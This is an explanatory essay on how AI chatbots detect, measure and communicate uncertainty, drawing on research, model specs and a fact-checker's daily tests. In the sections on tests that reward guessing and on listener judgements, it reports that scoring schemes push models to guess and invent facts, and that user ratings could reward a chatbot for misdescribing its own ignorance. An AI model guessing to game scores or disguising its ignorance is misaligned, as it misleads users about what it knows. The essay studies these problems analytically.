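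The scores below combine how many cases a model found with how few false alarms it raised. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Faulty question, general knowledge | Own limits, general knowledge | Faulty question, mathematics | Own limits, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |

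Gemini 3 Flash answered the most questions correctly in both subjects but was the worst of these three at recognising gaps in its general knowledge. Qwen3-235B, one of the largest open models, scored 84.8 for recognising its own limits in mathematics. A version trained to reason at length before answering solved slightly more problems but scored zero for recognising its limits. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on solvable problems leads a model to expect a solution, so it attributes its failures to the question.

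More capable models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Training may also reduce the weakness. When Ren and colleagues rewarded two small models for identifying the source of their uncertainty in rewritten mathematics problems, the models also improved on the general-knowledge questions.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

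In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what such training teaches. They trained ten small open models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the answer key for each set defined which option was correct.

Before training, the models' written estimates had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, even though the test questions came from different categories. The comparison is not exact, because after training the researchers read the estimates from the network's internal activity.

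They then compared the estimates with the consistency of the models' answers. Consistency is 1 if a model gives all of its probability to one option and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has an accuracy of 1% but a consistency of 0.88.

On unfamiliar material, the models' estimates of their accuracy correlated more strongly with their consistency than with their actual accuracy. For one model trained on medical questions, the correlations on other medical topics were 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It never estimated its accuracy at less than 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, although it often did far worse because it consistently chose the same wrong option.

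The pattern was reversed in arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions. When the same model was trained on arithmetic instead, its estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science and medicine, their estimates again matched consistency more closely. Across 38,581 test questions, the estimates matched accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

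A model can use the consistency of its own answers on any question, but it has to learn its accuracy from answer keys, one subject at a time. Yax and colleagues compare consistency to introspection and accuracy to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model. They found that the models picked up consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

Consistency depends only on the probabilities a model gives to its answers, so Tomov and colleagues' proof applies to it. Yax and colleagues used only questions with one right answer. A model that judged itself by consistency would presumably report low confidence when asked to name a French city, and high confidence when asked for a birth year that it always gets wrong.

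The models in this experiment were small and had to answer without reasoning first, so larger models may judge themselves better. People may have a similar limitation. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment on visual perception in which people's confidence also followed the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy. Yax and colleagues suspect that a model can't detect some of its confident errors from its internal signals, because a false belief learned from bad text can produce the same signals as a true one. A model that can look up the parish register could find such an error by checking its answer there.

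## What an AI system should say about its doubt

A model unsure of a painter's birth year can check the parish register, but it cannot settle every doubt by looking something up. Suppose a traveller tells a chatbot that her flight lands at 14:10 next Friday and her train leaves the airport at 15:00, and asks whether she will catch it. Suppose also that 90% of passengers with only hand luggage catch such a train, but only 40% of those who check a bag do. If half of all passengers check a bag, a chatbot that knows nothing else about her should give her a 65% chance.

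At least six kinds of reply could be honest:

| Reply | When it fits | In the traveller's case |
|---|---|---|
| State the odds | The chatbot can't easily find out anything that would change them much | She has about a 65% chance |
| Ask for a missing detail | The user knows something relevant | Whether she will check a bag |
| Look it up | A record exists that the chatbot can reach | Whether the 15:00 train runs on Fridays |
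| Calculate | The chatbot has the facts but has not worked out what follows from them | How long she has if one of the times is in another time zone |
| Admit ignorance | Somebody else knows | How long the passport queue usually is, which the airport's staff know |
| Say that no one can know yet | The matter is still open | Whether a storm will delay the flight |

Whether a question is worth asking depends on what she will do with the answer. Suppose a ticket valid only for the 15:00 train costs €20, a replacement costs €60 if she misses it, and a flexible ticket costs €50. With a 65% chance of catching the train, the cheap ticket has an expected cost of 20 + 0.35 × 60 = €41, so she should buy it. If the chatbot asks about her luggage first, she will buy the cheap ticket if she has only hand luggage (expected cost €26) and the flexible one if she is checking a bag (€50). The average is €38,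 so asking saves her €3 on average. If the flexible ticket cost €60, she should buy the cheap one in either case, so asking would save her nothing.

### Whose doubt the reply describes

The 65% describes the chatbot's information. On the day of the flight, other people may be able to do better:

| Observer | What the observer knows | Chance of catching the train |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | The general figures | 65% |
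| The traveller, once she has heard those figures | Also that she has only hand luggage | 90% |
| An airline dispatcher who has spoken to her | Also that the plane is running 40 minutes late | 5% |

A week earlier, the dispatcher could not have known about the delay either, so "No one can know yet" was a reasonable reply then, but it would be false on the day.

A chatbot can report its own credence without knowing what anyone else knows. If it says that experts are unsure, or that nobody knows, that is a further claim about other observers and needs its own evidence. Getting this claim wrong or leaving it out can harm users even if the chatbot's odds are well calibrated. A traveller who hears that nobody knows about delays has no reason to ring the airline, while one who hears only that the chatbot doesn't know may spend an afternoon looking for a forecast that doesn't exist.

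### Follow-up questions

A user can sometimes remove a model's doubt with one reply, as with the question about John Smith's birth year. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't say in which country. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a well-known collection of Google queries are similarly ambiguous.

Someone who looks only at the conversation so far will call the model's doubt aleatoric, because those words do not determine the answer. On this view, a follow-up question replaces the conversation with a longer one about which the model is less unsure, but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the original. The same doubt is epistemic to someone who takes into account that the model can ask for the country.

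Kirchhof and colleagues also apply an argument from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, in which the doubt is epistemic until the model stops asking questions, then aleatoric, and epistemic again if the model generates another question. They conclude that in a conversation it is "ultimately subjective" which uncertainties are reducible.

The argument shows that the ability to ask questions changes which uncertainty is reducible, but it doesn't show that the classification is subjective. A model that can ask questions and one limited to a single reply are different observers. If a model stops asking only to avoid annoying the user, one more question would still resolve its uncertainty. Asking wouldn't resolve it if the user didn't know the missing detail either, a possibility Kirchhof and colleagues raise themselves.

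They also describe three bad policies. A model may ask so many questions that the user loses interest, give a long answer that covers every possibility, or silently assume the missing details. The last is probably the hardest for a user to notice, because an answer that depends on a hidden assumption looks like any other.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that pretraining predictably causes some errors like this. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

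Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests of language models discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine worked this way. In the tenth, another language model marked the answers out of 10, and "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

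They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's probability of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

The denominator is positive for any t below 1, so the expected score is positive exactly when c is greater than t. The model should therefore answer if its confidence is above the threshold and abstain if it is below.

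| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering at 65% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm varies between users and applications. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question to state its threshold, even if the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Developers then don't have to guess how cautious the model should be, one model can do best at every threshold, and testers can check whether it becomes more cautious as the penalty rises. They also want to change the scoring of existing popular tests, because developers would have little reason to care about a few separate tests for invented facts.

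Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, the usual scoring still rewards a guess.

### When the source of the doubt matters

The threshold rule uses only the total probability of being right. Under a 75% threshold, a model that is 65% sure of its answer should say "I don't know", whether the question is how a biased coin will land, when the painter was born or whether the traveller will catch her train. But the same probability calls for a different next step in each case, as it did with the fair coin, Young's box and the digit of π. The model should state the odds for the coin, look up the painter's birth year and ask the traveller about her luggage.

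Asking about luggage would raise the model's expected score in this test from 0 to 0.3. If she has only hand luggage, the model can answer "yes" with 90% confidence, for an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. If she is checking a bag, its best answer is "no" with 60% confidence, which is below the threshold, so it should abstain and score 0. These cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.3, but the model has no comparable question to ask about the coin.

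A test could include this choice by letting the model ask a question or run a search for a small penalty. To do well, the model would need to estimate how much it could learn, which the previous section showed is hard for many models. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their analysis. In their example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. They associate this hidden context with aleatoric uncertainty, though the model could resolve it by asking the user one question.

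When many people rely on the same system, one unknown fact can affect them all. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells each of 1,000 travellers that she has a 10% chance of missing her train. If the risk comes from unrelated delays, about 100 of them will miss their trains. If it comes from a 10% chance that the chatbot's timetable is out of date, either all of them will miss their trains or none will, so the developer should worry much more about the timetable.

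In medicine, knowing the source of uncertainty can help clinicians decide how much further assessment is worth doing. Large, Galletly and colleagues (2017), in *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment*, reviewed meta-analyses and concluded that much of the uncertainty about suicide is due to chance rather than lack of knowledge. If they are right, asking a patient more questions may help clinicians understand and treat that person without making the prediction much more certain. Their conclusion is about what clinicians can find out with present methods, so a chatbot that claimed nobody could ever predict suicide better would be going beyond the evidence.

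### "I'm fairly sure" and "there's a good chance"

People already have ways to show where their doubt comes from. Fox and Ulkumen begin with President Obama's decision in 2011 to raid a compound in Pakistan. He described the evidence that Osama bin Laden was living there as "a 55/45 situation". He also worried that the raid might go wrong by chance even if bin Laden was there. Better intelligence could have reduced the first doubt more than the second.

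*Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) tested in six studies whether English speakers use "sure" and "confident" for missing knowledge, and "chance" and "probability" for randomness. The first study used 965 statements of uncertainty from two years of *New York Times* articles, which two judges who did not know the hypothesis classified.

| What the statement was like | "Sure", "confident" or "certain" | "Chance", "likely" or "probability" |
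|---|---|---|
| About a past event | 55% | 45% |
| About a future event | 29% | 71% |
| About something the speaker could partly influence | 79% | 21% |
| About something the speaker could not influence | 31% | 69% |
| A prediction from calculation or logic | 6% | 94% |

In another study, 154 students said whether "sure" or "chance" sounded more natural for events such as getting good grades that semester, and then filled in a percentage. They chose "sure" more often for events they considered knowable, even after the researchers allowed for differences in probability. They also chose it more often for events they considered probable, and the average percentage was 75% with "sure" and 53% with "chance". The choice of wording therefore reflects both how likely an event seems and what kind of doubt the speaker has.

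Listeners notice the difference too. Students read pairs of statements, such as one speaker saying he was "70% sure" that he would win a poker tournament and another saying he thought he had a "70% chance". They then matched the speakers with descriptions of what each was thinking about, such as his own skill or the skill of all the players. The 105 students in the main analysis matched an average of 7.8 of 10 items as the researchers had predicted, compared with 5 expected from guessing.

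Wording can also affect which evidence people use. In the last study, 299 students imagined a friend named Tom and judged whether he had worn a cap the day before. They read how strong their impression of having seen him in a cap was, and how often he usually wore one. Those who completed the sentence "I am __% sure" gave more weight to the impression, and those who estimated a "% chance" gave more weight to the habit. The two groups' average percentages did not differ significantly.

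This suggests that a chatbot should not use the two wordings interchangeably. If it has failed to find the painter's birth year, "I'm 65% sure" is a better warning than "there's a 65% chance", which may make a fact the chatbot doesn't know sound like a random outcome.

However, people don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly. In *Modeling the Subjective Perception of Uncertainty*, Lob and Frey gave 185 people choices and lotteries with low or high levels of each kind. Increasing either kind made participants perceive more of both. People may therefore notice a difference in wording without being able to say which doubt more information would remove.

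### How listeners judge a speaker in doubt

The wording also affects how competent a speaker seems. Løhre and Teigen (2023), in *When leaders disclose uncertainty*, had 259 people read about two leaders, a chief executive choosing between two projects and a health minister choosing between two strategies. Some read that "it is" quite uncertain which option was better, and others that "I am" quite uncertain. The competence index below runs from 1 to 7.

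| | "It is" | "I am" |
|---|---|---|
| Quite uncertain | 4.69 | 3.82 |
| Quite certain | 4.72 | 4.93 |

A leader who attributed the doubt to the situation seemed about as competent as one who was certain, while one who admitted personal doubt seemed much less so. The gap was 0.89 standard deviations in this experiment and 0.45 across the whole series. Participants also said leaders should be open about uncertainty and rated those who admitted personal doubt as more honest.

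These were human leaders in written scenarios, and people may judge chatbots differently. If they don't, training a chatbot on users' ratings could reward it for describing its own ignorance as uncertainty in the world. Developers could check for this by asking the chatbot questions whose answers are easy to look up and counting how often it says the answer is uncertain.

Stating certainty as a number can also make people trust an answer too much. Kirchhof and colleagues cite users who said they accepted a model's output without checking it once its stated certainty was high enough. They expect people to decide better when a model also explains which answers are possible and what would settle the question.

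### What developers ask for in writing

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from 2024, had separate default behaviours for asking clarifying questions when necessary, expressing uncertainty and using the right tool for the job (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). These correspond to several of the replies the travel chatbot could give.

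In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One value, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another, human agency, means helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new part explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what somebody wants. If the traveller mentioned her suitcase earlier, the chatbot should not need to ask about it.

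Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, says Claude should be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning. Calibration is easier to measure than transparency, because testers can compare stated probabilities with results. OpenAI's value of human agency seems to give a stronger reason to tell the user how she could find out more.

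An AI system can be calibrated and truthful about its uncertainty and still have more than one reply to choose from. It could say "About 65%", or give the same figure and then ask about luggage. Worked examples could help it choose, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

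A written rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully follow its updated Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026).

### Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and published its first results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The five criteria were accuracy, transparency (including whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

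The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a few cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

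None of these mistakes involved predicting a chance event. A search could have corrected the outdated answers, and asking where the user lived could have shown which of the four nations' rules applied. The chatbot could also have given all four rules without asking, which would have been quick.

Inconsistency is harder for users to notice. Full Fact could compare Sunday's answer with Monday's, but someone who asks only once may have no sign that the chatbot would have answered differently a day later.

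### One number or a named source

The best argument for giving one calibrated number is that anyone can check it. If a chatbot gives each of 1,000 travellers a 65% chance of catching their train, about 650 of them should catch it. There is no similar check for a claim that 27% of the variance is epistemic, because the figure depends on which missing facts the analyst counts. Here the 27% is the share that comes from not knowing about the luggage, and the figure wouldn't help the traveller.

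One number is also enough for a single bet if the person can't learn more before placing it. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that numbers are better when the recipient is another program, which can compare them with a threshold. A wrong explanation may do more harm than none. For example, if a chatbot attributes its uncertainty to chance when it only lacks information, the user could stop looking for an answer that exists.

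However, a calibrated number may leave out most of what the user needs. An estimate of 65% is calibrated for all passengers together, but it is wrong both for those with hand luggage and for those with checked bags. If models wrote out their probabilities, as Wagner and Abend propose, such numbers would be easier to read, but the traveller still wouldn't learn which fact would change her probability.

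The chatbot can give both sides most of what they want by stating conditional probabilities. It could tell the traveler that she has about a 65% chance, which rises to 90% if she has only hand luggage and falls to 40% if she checks a bag. Testers can check all three numbers, and she can see which fact matters. This works without her knowing the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" or the chatbot deciding which one describes the uncertainty about her luggage.

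This works best when only a few important facts are missing and the chatbot knows which ones. It does not help with errors the chatbot never suspects, such as treating an old timetable as current. Developers need other safeguards for those, such as making the chatbot check its sources' dates before it answers a question about a particular day.

Claims that no one can know yet are harder to quantify, but a chatbot can often say when the answer will be available. It could tell the traveller that a forecast made a week ahead is little help in predicting delays, and that the airline will probably have better information on the morning of the flight.
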